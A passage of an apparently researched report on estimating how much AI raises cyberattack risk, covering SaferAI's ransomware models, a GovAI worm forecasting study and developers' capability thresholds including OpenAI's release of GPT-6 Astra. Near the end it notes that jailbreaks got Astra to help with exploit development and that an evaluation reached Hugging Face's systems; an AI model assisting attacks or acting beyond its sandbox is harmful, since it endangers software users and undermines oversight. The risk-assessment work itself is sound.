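| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
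| Four other stages combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Expected annual loss | $104m | $245m | $555m |

The loss more than doubles with the AI of late 2025 and rises more than fivefold with the strongest AI, because modest increases in many factors multiply. No single factor doubles until AI can solve the hardest tasks, and then only the chance of success does.

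Murray and colleagues attribute the increase to individual factors by comparing logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Using the most likely values, the higher chance of success accounts for 57 percent of the increase with the AI of late 2025, and the larger number of groups for 21 percent. With the strongest AI, the shares are 44 and 34 percent. The number of groups therefore matters more as the AI improves, and it is also the factor on which the human experts had the least evidence.

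SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, because a single product would hide how unsure the experts were. It fits a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range for every factor. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together instead of averaging them out. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, organises the calculation.

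In 100,000 runs using the simulated experts' estimates, the 90 percent range for annual loss was $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with the strongest AI. The upper end is about 200 times the lower end for the late-2025 AI and almost 100 times for the strongest AI. The ranges overlap so much that the model provides only weak evidence of which level of AI causes more damage in absolute terms, even though each expert's estimates mostly rise with the stronger AI.

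The most frequent result for late 2025 was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. The baseline is the product of the factors' most likely values. When the factors are this uncertain and skewed, a simulation's most frequent result is usually well below that product, so the similar figures do not mean that AI had no effect. The like-for-like comparison is between $104 million and $245 million.

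The ranges describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The upper end of $1.7 billion therefore does not mean there is a 5 percent chance that criminals will cause more damage than that next year.

### Results across the nine scenarios

In SaferAI's models, AI at late-2025 capability increases the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for invoice phishing. The strongest AI modeled raises the loss further, and uncertainty grows in nearly every scenario as capability rises.

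The two exceptions are espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the expected loss falls. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable AI tools could slow down or mislead a skilled team, which may explain part of the fall. Some of it also comes from the arithmetic. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

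An invented example shows why this matters. The method's rule for the average of an unbounded quantity is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A baseline for the number of attackers with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40 has an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of only 6 to 16, the average is 11. The estimated number of attackers then falls by almost a fifth with AI, even though the expert raised the most likely value. The results for these two scenarios are therefore not good evidence that AI protects large companies or defence contractors.

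The increase comes mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others. The number of attempts per actor is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts cited limited infrastructure and the greater risk of being caught as constraints. In the models, AI does not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, contrary to a common assumption in public debate.

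There is little sign that AI leads ransomware groups to attack larger victims. The number of groups attacking small companies rises, while the number attacking large ones hardly changes. In attacks meant to cause power cuts, the strongest AI leads more attackers to target large utilities, but successful attacks on large utilities increase less than those on small ones.

AI raises an attack's chance of success mainly at the stages of getting into the network, running code, gaining administrator rights, moving between machines and doing the final damage. Defenders might try to strengthen their defenses at these same stages, though their order of importance changes from scenario to scenario. Murray and colleagues call all these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

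### How far to trust the conversion

Two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, have to represent every skill an attacker needs. Neither tests whether a model can deceive people, yet phishing had the largest estimated increase. The simulated experts' reasoning referred to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. These abilities are real, but the benchmarks don't measure them, so the estimate depends more on a language model's general knowledge than on any measurement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that reported phishing did not surge after ChatGPT appeared, which is a reason for caution about a large increase from better emails.

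Another weakness is that the method assigns the same risk to any two models that can solve the hardest benchmark task. "AI that solves the hardest tasks" was hypothetical in late 2025, when the best BountyBench agent found only 12.5 percent of the flaws. A year later, the newest models are probably near or beyond the top of the method's scale, judging by how well Mythos Preview did on AISI's expert puzzles in the spring.

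For some scenarios, this progress has already changed which estimate applies. For a power cut at a large utility, the simulated experts reasoned that the AI of late 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve the hardest tasks probably could. Mythos Preview has since built such exploits. The risk model's higher estimate is therefore the better starting point today, although no human panel produced it.

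SaferAI also assumes that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for safeguards by adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets such access. That factor should multiply only the increase in losses due to AI, because criminals without AI still attack. If half the groups had access, the expected ransomware loss with the AI of late 2025 would be 104 + 0.5 × (245 − 104), or about $175 million. Halving the whole $245 million would give $123 million, which is too low because it also halves the $104 million loss expected without AI.

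All nine models hold defences constant. This is a serious omission for software that its makers patch quickly, as Mozilla does. It matters less for the ransomware scenario, where attackers get in through flaws that already have patches, which small companies have been slow to install.

Whether the stages of an attack are independent can affect the result more than any individual estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages, and that each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time against the weaker half of companies and 30 percent of the time against the stronger half. The average for a stage is 60 percent, so treating the stages as independent gives the attack an 8 percent chance of success. The correct figure is 30 percent, because almost all the successes are against the weaker companies, where every stage is likely to succeed.

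SaferAI tries to avoid this error by asking experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at each stage, given success at the previous one. An expert who imagines a successful break-in should assume that the company's security is probably weak and give a higher probability for the next stage. But experts may not adjust enough, and the industry statistics behind the baseline were not collected for attacks that had succeeded at the previous stage. The model also leaves out connections between the larger factors. If AI makes ransomware more likely to succeed, higher profits should attract more groups, but the experts estimate the number of groups separately.

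Nobody has yet tested the results against real attacks. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before controlled studies of uplift. They also point out that one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and that security companies should be able to see this rise. But the simulated experts' most likely figure is a rise of only 25 percent, from 200 to 250 attempts. That would be difficult to detect because one count of active ransomware groups grew by 40 percent between 2023 and 2024. AI models also improve so quickly that it would be hard to link a change in attacks to any particular level of capability.

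### Whether to ask experts for the total instead

A simpler alternative to these risk models is to describe a new AI model to security experts in full and ask how much damage they expect. Critics of SaferAI's approach argue that this would probably give a better estimate. A benchmark score captures very little about a model like Mythos Preview, whereas experts asked directly could also consider the security flaws it has found, who has access to it and how defenders are responding.

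The critics' stronger argument is that a fixed product of factors can't allow for developments outside the chain, while an expert estimating the total can, at least roughly. Attacks may multiply once a method becomes profitable. If losses grow large enough, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. AI could also make possible a kind of attack that no scenario includes.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older research on expert judgement found that breaking a question down improves the answers. When experts give only a total, they may be imagining different attacks, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or understood the question differently. A total also doesn't show which stage of an attack AI helps most, which defenders need to know to decide where to spend money.

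The critics don't accept that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow estimate but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the estimates combine. The modeller has then made that choice for them, so the final range leaves out their disagreement and is too narrow. This is a good objection, because SaferAI's method makes its strongest assumptions about how the factors connect, and the experts gave no numbers for those connections.

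SaferAI accepts part of this criticism, warning in its methodology paper that dividing a scenario too finely can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. The researchers think their main limitation is probably their reliance on two benchmarks, and they are working on adding other evidence, including results from cyber ranges, records of what models did during tests, and data on real incidents. They would also like to collect overall estimates alongside the detailed ones and use them to check the detailed models, but have lacked the time and money.

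Collecting both direct estimates and estimates from a detailed risk model seems right, because the two methods fail in different ways. Someone who has to decide whether to release an AI model this month should probably give more weight to a direct judgement, since it can use everything known about that AI model. The detailed risk model is more useful for finding out why two experts disagree, or which measurement would change their minds. If a panel's direct estimate for small-company ransomware were ten times the product of its separate estimates, researchers would know to check whether the risk model is missing something important or the panel has misjudged the total.

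The case for asking directly is even stronger for large-scale attacks. The ransomware scenario adds up the losses from well over a hundred separate attacks a year, each costing less than $1 million. Even its highest total in the table is about 0.1 percent of the cost of ordinary cybercrime. An expected loss also can't be used on its own to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because many small attacks and one rare, huge attack can have the same expected loss.

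Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such rare, very costly events badly and that these events need separate models. They also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a stated amount. Halstead and Righetti asked their forecasters for the probability that damage would exceed $10 billion.

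## Expert forecasts that assume a given capability: the computer worm study

In a study published by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) in July 2026, Halstead and Righetti estimated how much more damage computer worms like WannaCry and NotPetya would do if AI let many more people write the kind of exploit behind those attacks. The study is the fullest public attempt to estimate the likelihood of one kind of catastrophe from one named capability. GovAI had already tried a similar approach in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which combines a simple model with historical cases and expert judgement.

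Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because they believed that one narrow skill was holding most attackers back. The method suits other attacks less well. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examined two ways of causing $100 billion in damage through the grid and found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either, so a forecast that assumes one new skill would be of little use there.

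### The assumed capability

The exploit in question, which Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", works without the victim doing anything, lets an attacker run code on a remote computer, gives at least an administrator's control of that computer, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. A worm with such an exploit can spread on its own and destroy backups as well as files. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 would not qualify as elite exploits, because the victim had to visit a web page.

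The forecasters had to assume that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI enabled 25 percent of individual professional hackers to write such an exploit in three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that the AI was an open-weight model without safeguards.

### The survey

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Some were experts on cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, and the others were "superforecasters", people with very good records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

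| Wave | Dates | Experts | Superforecasters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | July–August 2025 | 8 | 13 | Direct estimates of risk, factors over three months, safeguards, date of the capability |
| Second | December 2025–January 2026 | 4 | 13 | Factors over twelve months |

The study's headline probabilities therefore date from the summer of 2025. The sample was also only four experts, so the median is the average of the two middle answers, and one person's change of mind can shift it substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute's own study of biological risks, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, had 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters.

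Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Participants read a 16-page version of the report that left out the researchers' own estimates. Unlike SaferAI's panel, they did not see each other's reasons or revise their answers after a discussion.

### Is the exploit really the bottleneck?

The best evidence is the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA exploits in 2017. WannaCry and NotPetya, the only major worms since 2009, appeared within eleven weeks of the leak. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down after it attracted media attention.

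Prices suggest that elite exploits are hard to make. Brokers pay $1–7 million for one, and prices would not stay that high if tens of thousands of lone hackers could supply them. In 2016, Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for a comparable way into Android phones and received no viable entries in six months. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost the NSA between $100,000 and $1 million to develop, almost all of it for skilled labour. The equivalent today would probably require a chain of three or four exploits.

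They also used Claude to sort 287 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited since 2020. Claude identified about one elite exploit a year up to 2024 and five in 2025, none of them developed by a lone hacker. Nobody outside the project has checked this analysis.

The argument is weaker on what an attacker still has to do after getting the exploit. About a million hobbyists had access to the leaked tools, and some of them would surely have liked to release a destructive worm, but only North Korea and Russia did so before most computers had received the fix. Even North Korea's worm was full of errors. The respondents' medians reflect this difficulty.

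| Class of actor | Can write an elite exploit: Halstead and Righetti / experts / superforecasters | Can do the rest, given an exploit: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
| Individual professionals | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
| Leading cyber states | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
| Most capable states | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

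On these figures, an individual professional who already had an exploit would still probably fail to build the worm, even though everyone agrees that the exploit is the harder part. Building the worm would therefore remain a bottleneck if AI only wrote exploits. Halstead and Righetti reply that a model good at writing exploits would probably be good at writing worms too, since both depend on general coding skill. That seems right, but it means the expected increase in risk comes from AI's broader programming ability as well as from the capability named in the condition.

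A worm may also not need elite exploits. Reviewers of the study suggested that it could combine many weaker exploits or spread when people visit a popular website. It could also use AI to change its own code as it spreads, a type that Halstead and Righetti leave out. Scientific American has reported on a prototype AI-powered worm, tested in an isolated virtual environment, that does not depend on a single weakness. If any of these routes works, the risk could rise before the condition in the survey is met.

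### Who would release a worm

Halstead and Righetti asked how likely it was that at least one member of each class would be willing to release a data-damaging worm within a year, if able.

| Class of actor | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 4% | 60% | 90% |
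| Leading cyber states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figures for individuals are high because there are so many individuals. Lone hackers released between four and nine destructive worms from 1998 to 2005, so a population of a million very likely includes someone willing to release one. Willingness generally falls as skill rises, which is the main reason to worry about AI that gives skill to individuals.

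The medians for criminal groups range from 4 to 90 percent because the historical record fits several explanations. Criminals were probably able to release a destructive worm in the 2000s but never did. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million computers and drew so much attention that the group behind it was afraid to use it for a major attack. This suggests that criminals avoid attacks that would provoke a large police response. But the category also includes terrorist groups, which might not care about being caught, and nobody knows whether any of them had the skill to build a worm then.

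Halstead and Righetti estimated the figure for this class by dividing the individuals' rate by 10 to 100, because there are that many fewer groups than individuals. This gives 2 to 17 percent a year if groups and individuals have similar motives. They chose a figure near the bottom of that range because criminal groups have more to lose.

The disagreement about states is partly over how to interpret North Korea's behaviour. North Korea released WannaCry, has little internet infrastructure of its own to protect and needs money, so it might release more worms if it could. But it has earned far more from targeted thefts, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and may have concluded that worms make little money. Russia has not released a worm since NotPetya, even during its full-scale war in Ukraine. The damage NotPetya did to Russian companies may have deterred it, or it may prefer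 to save its exploits for spying.

The absence of an attack is evidence that an attacker was unwilling only if the attacker was able to carry it out. It is unclear whether mid-tier groups and North Korea were able to, so the absence of attacks doesn't show whether they lacked the ability or the willingness.

### The factor model

The first of the study's two methods combines these estimates. For each class, the calculation is

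chance of an attack = chance of writing the exploit × chance of doing the rest × chance that someone is willing

The chance that at least one class attacks is 1 minus the product of each class's chance of not attacking. Multiplying this chance by the damage gives the expected loss from the year's first major worm. Halstead and Righetti count only the first worm because it might lead either to better defences or to imitators. They used their own damage range of $1–150 billion and did not ask the respondents about damage.

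The disagreement about willingness has a large effect on the estimated risk. Without further AI progress, simply multiplying the medians in the two tables gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 4 percent using Halstead and Righetti's figures, 26 percent using the superforecasters' and 38 percent using the experts'. Most of the experts' figure comes from the most capable states, while most of the superforecasters' comes from criminal groups and leading cyber states.

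The experts' result looks too high. If the yearly chance of an attack had been 38 percent since 2018, the chance of no attack in the eight years through 2025 would have been only 2 percent. Respondents may have been thinking of smaller worms, since the willingness question sets no minimum damage, but the model counts every worm as causing at least $1 billion in damage.

Halstead and Righetti used Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying medians, and found that the assumed capability would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. The upper ends of the 90 percent ranges are 10 to 100 times the lower ends. This method also assumes that AI does not help defenders.

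The estimated yearly chance of an attack depends heavily on whether AI also helps with the rest of the worm. Suppose individual professionals have a 25 percent chance of being able to write the exploit, and Halstead and Righetti's other medians stay the same. If AI gives no help with the remaining work, the yearly chance of an attack rises only from 4 to 6 percent. If AI raises the professionals' chance of doing that work from 8 to 80 percent (an invented figure), the yearly chance of an attack rises to about 20 percent.

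The factor model also makes the simplifying assumption that everyone in a class is equally capable, so a 25 percent chance means that either all the professionals can write the exploit or none can. Under the survey's condition, a quarter of them definitely can. An 85 percent chance that at least one professional is willing corresponds to about two willing people on average. If each of them has a 25 percent chance of being among the capable, the chance that at least one is both willing and capable is 38 percent. The model instead multiplies 85 percent by 25 percent, which gives 21 percent, so on this point it probably understates the risk from individuals.

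### The direct estimates

In the second method, respondents estimated the totals directly. Those in the first wave estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, then the total damage from all data-damaging worms that year. They answered once assuming no further improvement in AI and once assuming the new capability.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Baseline | With the capability | Increase |
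|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected total damage, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| Expected total damage, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

The superforecasters' baseline is close to the 4 percent that the historical record suggests for $10 billion attacks. The experts' baseline is near the top of the plausible range.

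Halstead and Righetti see the increases as a sign that respondents consider elite exploits a key bottleneck. The two groups agree fairly well on the size of the increase, but every respondent had just read a shortened version of a report built around the bottleneck idea, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had reached the same view independently.

Respondents also reasonably took the condition to imply changes beyond this one skill. Several pointed out that AI able to do this for lone hackers would probably strengthen criminal groups and states too. The tripling therefore measures how much more dangerous a world with such AI would be, not the effect of exploit writing alone. A developer that removed only this skill from its model might not remove all the extra risk.

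### Why the methods give different amounts

The median expert's direct estimates imply that the capability would add $52 billion a year in losses, and the median superforecaster's imply $23 billion. The factor model gives $1–10 billion. Its figure is lower partly because it leaves out every worm after the first, but most of the gap probably comes from how the respondents handled extreme losses.

The forecasters gave a probability for each of several ranges of total damage. In both groups, the median probability of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was about 0.1 percent, even in the baseline. If a loss in that range averages $3 trillion, this adds $3 billion a year to expected damage, almost a third of the superforecasters' baseline. The factor model excludes such losses because its upper bound is $150 billion.

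People find it hard to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but here that difference changes the expected damage by billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti consider the $10–15 billion baselines implausible, because worms causing at least $1 billion in damage have averaged only about $1 billion a year since 2009. They also combined the respondents' baseline chances of a $10 billion worm with damage of $10–100 billion, which gave $2.4 billion a year for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters. The $10–15 billion baselines are six to ten times as high, though the same people answered both questions.

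The estimated chance of a $10 billion worm is more useful than either set of dollar figures, because it doesn't depend on guesses about trillion-dollar losses. The three- to fivefold increase also seems more reliable than the dollar amounts, because someone who overestimates the damage from worms will tend to do so both with and without the new capability, and much of the error cancels in the ratio.

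### From a conditional estimate to a forecast

The experts' 41 percent estimate is conditional, so an overall forecast for 2026 must also account for the chance that the condition isn't met. The survey's baseline can serve as the probability of an attack in that case, but it is probably a little low because it assumes no further progress in AI. AI could improve and still fall just short of the condition, for example by enabling 20 percent of professionals instead of 25 percent.

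| Chance the condition holds | Overall chance of a $10 billion worm, experts | Overall chance, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% |

In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the study's summary. (A later section puts each date a year later.) Someone with those views might have given it a 10 percent chance of arriving in time to affect 2026. The experts' overall forecast would then have been about 15 percent, barely above their baseline.

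Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative, meaning that the capability will probably arrive sooner. Mythos Preview built an exploit against the FreeBSD operating system that had three of the four elite properties. It lacked only reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD. But Anthropic's specialists got that result with a large computing budget, while the condition is about moderately skilled people. When Halstead and Righetti finished the study, no Mythos-level model was available without strong safeguards. They thought the condition had not been met but could not rule out that an unrestricted Mythos-level model would meet it.

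Such models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, have since become available, so the part of the condition about access is nearly met. The part about skill remains uncertain because none of the tests described so far gave lone hackers an open model and three months to write an elite exploit.

It seems reasonable to give the condition a 50 percent chance of holding in 2027. That would put the overall chance of a $10 billion worm at 26 percent using the experts' figures or 10 percent using the superforecasters'. The lower figure is the better guide because the superforecasters' baseline fits the historical record more closely. Even 10 percent might be too high, because respondents were judging software as it stood in 2025, before Project Glasswing and similar efforts fixed thousands of flaws.

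The same conditional probability shouldn't be applied to every later year either. Halstead and Righetti expect the added risk to be clearest in roughly the first three months after a model's release, while users are still installing fixes. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous.

Events in 2026 can't show whether the respondents were right, because the conditional question assumed a study result that nobody obtained at the end of 2025, and the baseline question assumed that AI would stop improving. The respondents therefore won't get the feedback on their predictions that forecasting tournaments provide.

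### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The first wave also compared unrestricted open-weight release with two more cautious policies. In one, companies keep the model behind safeguards that a small team could not defeat in a week but a larger team could defeat in two months. In the other, seven organisations, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else.

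The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Many respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because capable groups could get around them or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Respondents doubted that a four-month head start was long enough to find and fix so many flaws, and some argued that releasing the model afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

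These answers only partly apply today. The safeguards question assumed that no open-weight model would be better than the best ones of August 2024, so attackers would have had no good alternative to the protected model. Attackers now have good alternatives, so one company's safeguards should reduce the risk by less than the respondents estimated. The head-start question assumed that seven organisations would get access, but Project Glasswing initially gave access to about 150, so the question may have been too pessimistic in this respect.

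Halstead and Righetti conclude that companies have good initial reasons to test for the capability and to consider safeguards if they find it. The survey supports this modest conclusion better than it supports any particular policy.

### Other public forecasts

Few public forecasting questions cover large AI-enabled attacks, and their wording makes them hard to compare with the worm study. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered only attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries that were attributed to a state and shown to have used AI. A criminal attack would not have counted, however much damage it did. The question attracted 67 forecasters between December 2025 and its deadline of 1 July 2026, and the initiative has since closed.

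Two older questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had a deadline at the end of 2024, and both resolved as "No".

| Question | What would have counted | Forecasters | Probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster | More than $1 billion in damage in a G20 country, widely blamed on an AI cyberattack | 82 | 0.5% |
| Major attack using language models | A death, $10 million in damage, or a hospital, government facility or large company unable to carry out basic functions | 132 | 0.4% |

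The first row describes Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...* (2023), and the second describes Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some...* (2023). The criteria in the second row come from Manifold, a prediction market that ran a copy of the question.

The forecasters were right both times, but the low probabilities are probably the final ones, from when the deadline was close. If so, they reflect how likely an attack seemed in the last weeks of 2024, not over a whole year, and it would be a mistake to use 0.5 percent as a yearly baseline.

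Metaculus lists a newer question, with a probability of 9 percent, on whether a cyberattack aimed at AI systems will cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028. The attackers need not use AI, so this is not a forecast of AI-enabled attacks, though it is easily mistaken for one.

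## Developers' capability thresholds and the likelihood judgements behind them

Forecasters in the worm study were asked for a probability. Developers make a similar judgement when they decide whether to release a model, but usually without a number. Most leading developers publish a safety framework that defines a level of hacking ability in advance, and they test new models against that level. If a model reaches it, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release.

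The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, and an outcome threshold is based on how much the model contributes to a specified damaging scenario. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm. It is the most direct kind, but the forum considers it hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. Capability thresholds are the most common kind for cyberattacks.

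### What the published levels name

| Developer | Level | What the model can do | Probability named | Loss named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | None | None |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal | None | None |
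| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | Implied, no figure | "Severe", no figure |
| Anthropic | No cyber level in its threshold table | – | – | – |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing the likelihood of severe harm, but it defines the two levels only by what a model can do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines probability and loss.

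Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. For the weapons thresholds, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This claim is explicitly about likelihood but includes no number. The first version of the policy, from 2023, did quantify the harm, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 3.4 uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats as one example.

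Anthropic still makes decisions because of cyber risk. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public in the spring. In November it announced a six-week delay to its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CyberScoop described this as a delay to the model's release, while Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described it as a delay to training. The policy's threshold table includes no cyber level that outsiders could use to judge either decision.

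The coding company Magic uses more numbers in its thresholds than the three larger developers do. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, one of Magic's triggers is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws. Another is a model that would give a talented student, with three months and $1 million of computing, a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but Magic puts no number on that chance.

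The harms these policies are meant to prevent are also larger than most of those discussed so far. Another NotPetya would cause far less damage than OpenAI's $100 billion cut-off. A developer could therefore correctly conclude that it had kept the risk of severe harm low, even if its model had made $10 billion attacks more likely.

### The judgement inside a threshold

A company that requires extra safeguards above a certain level, and not below it, is implicitly saying that the danger becomes unacceptable at about that level. The quantity it has to judge is

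added risk = chance of severe harm if the company releases the model − chance if it does not

Setting a capability threshold requires estimating how added risk grows with capability and deciding how much added risk is tolerable. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues for stating the tolerable amount as a numerical increase over a baseline. Its example is a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI.

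Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must also judge how much of the added risk its safeguards remove. The superforecasters in the worm study thought that one unrestricted capability would raise the yearly chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage from about 5 to 15 percent, an increase of 10 percentage points. A company willing to tolerate 1 point of added risk would need safeguards that prevent 90 percent of that increase, while one willing to tolerate only 0.01 points would need them to prevent 99.9 percent. OpenAI's standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk could describe either level.

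The risk attributed to a release also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose several companies release equally capable models in the same month, and together the models raise the yearly chance of an attack from 5 to 15 percent. Each company could truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing, because attackers would have used another model. In explaining why it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic made the related argument that the overall risk depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little. Its policy now requires the company to report the absolute risk from its models even when it justifies a release by comparison with competitors. This is a sensible safeguard against every company justifying its release in the same way.

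### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at Critical, shows how a company uses evaluation scores to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for Astra's successor.

OpenAI's models went from 27 to 76 percent on a capture-the-flag test between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

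That was enough for OpenAI to impose controls before anyone had confirmed the finding. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, mainly because of the separate incident in which an evaluation had reached Hugging Face's systems.

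OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) argues that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it may have seen the flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and used two previously unknown flaws.

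The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software, which experts supervised without giving Astra any ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

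Whether this meets the definition of Critical depends on the words "many" and "hardened". OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system. In tests by the outside tester Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Someone reading the definition more strictly could have placed Astra just below Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading even though it was expensive, which counts in its favour.

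To connect this capability to harm, OpenAI then considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system costing billions of dollars. For each, it asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker would need. It did not publish a probability for any of the scenarios.

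The laboratory results leave it unclear how close Astra is to the first scenario. The browser attack worked only when the browser opened a malicious file, and the operating-system attack required an account on the machine, while a worm like WannaCry needs neither. But Irregular also found that Astra could get into a widely used cloud database without logging in, which is closer to what a worm would need.

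Finally, OpenAI assessed its safeguards. Old jailbreaks produced no successful exploits, but automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. The company added protections against these and kept testing. An internal group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, the leadership agreed, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Some of the reasoning is in an internal report that OpenAI considers too useful to attackers to publish.

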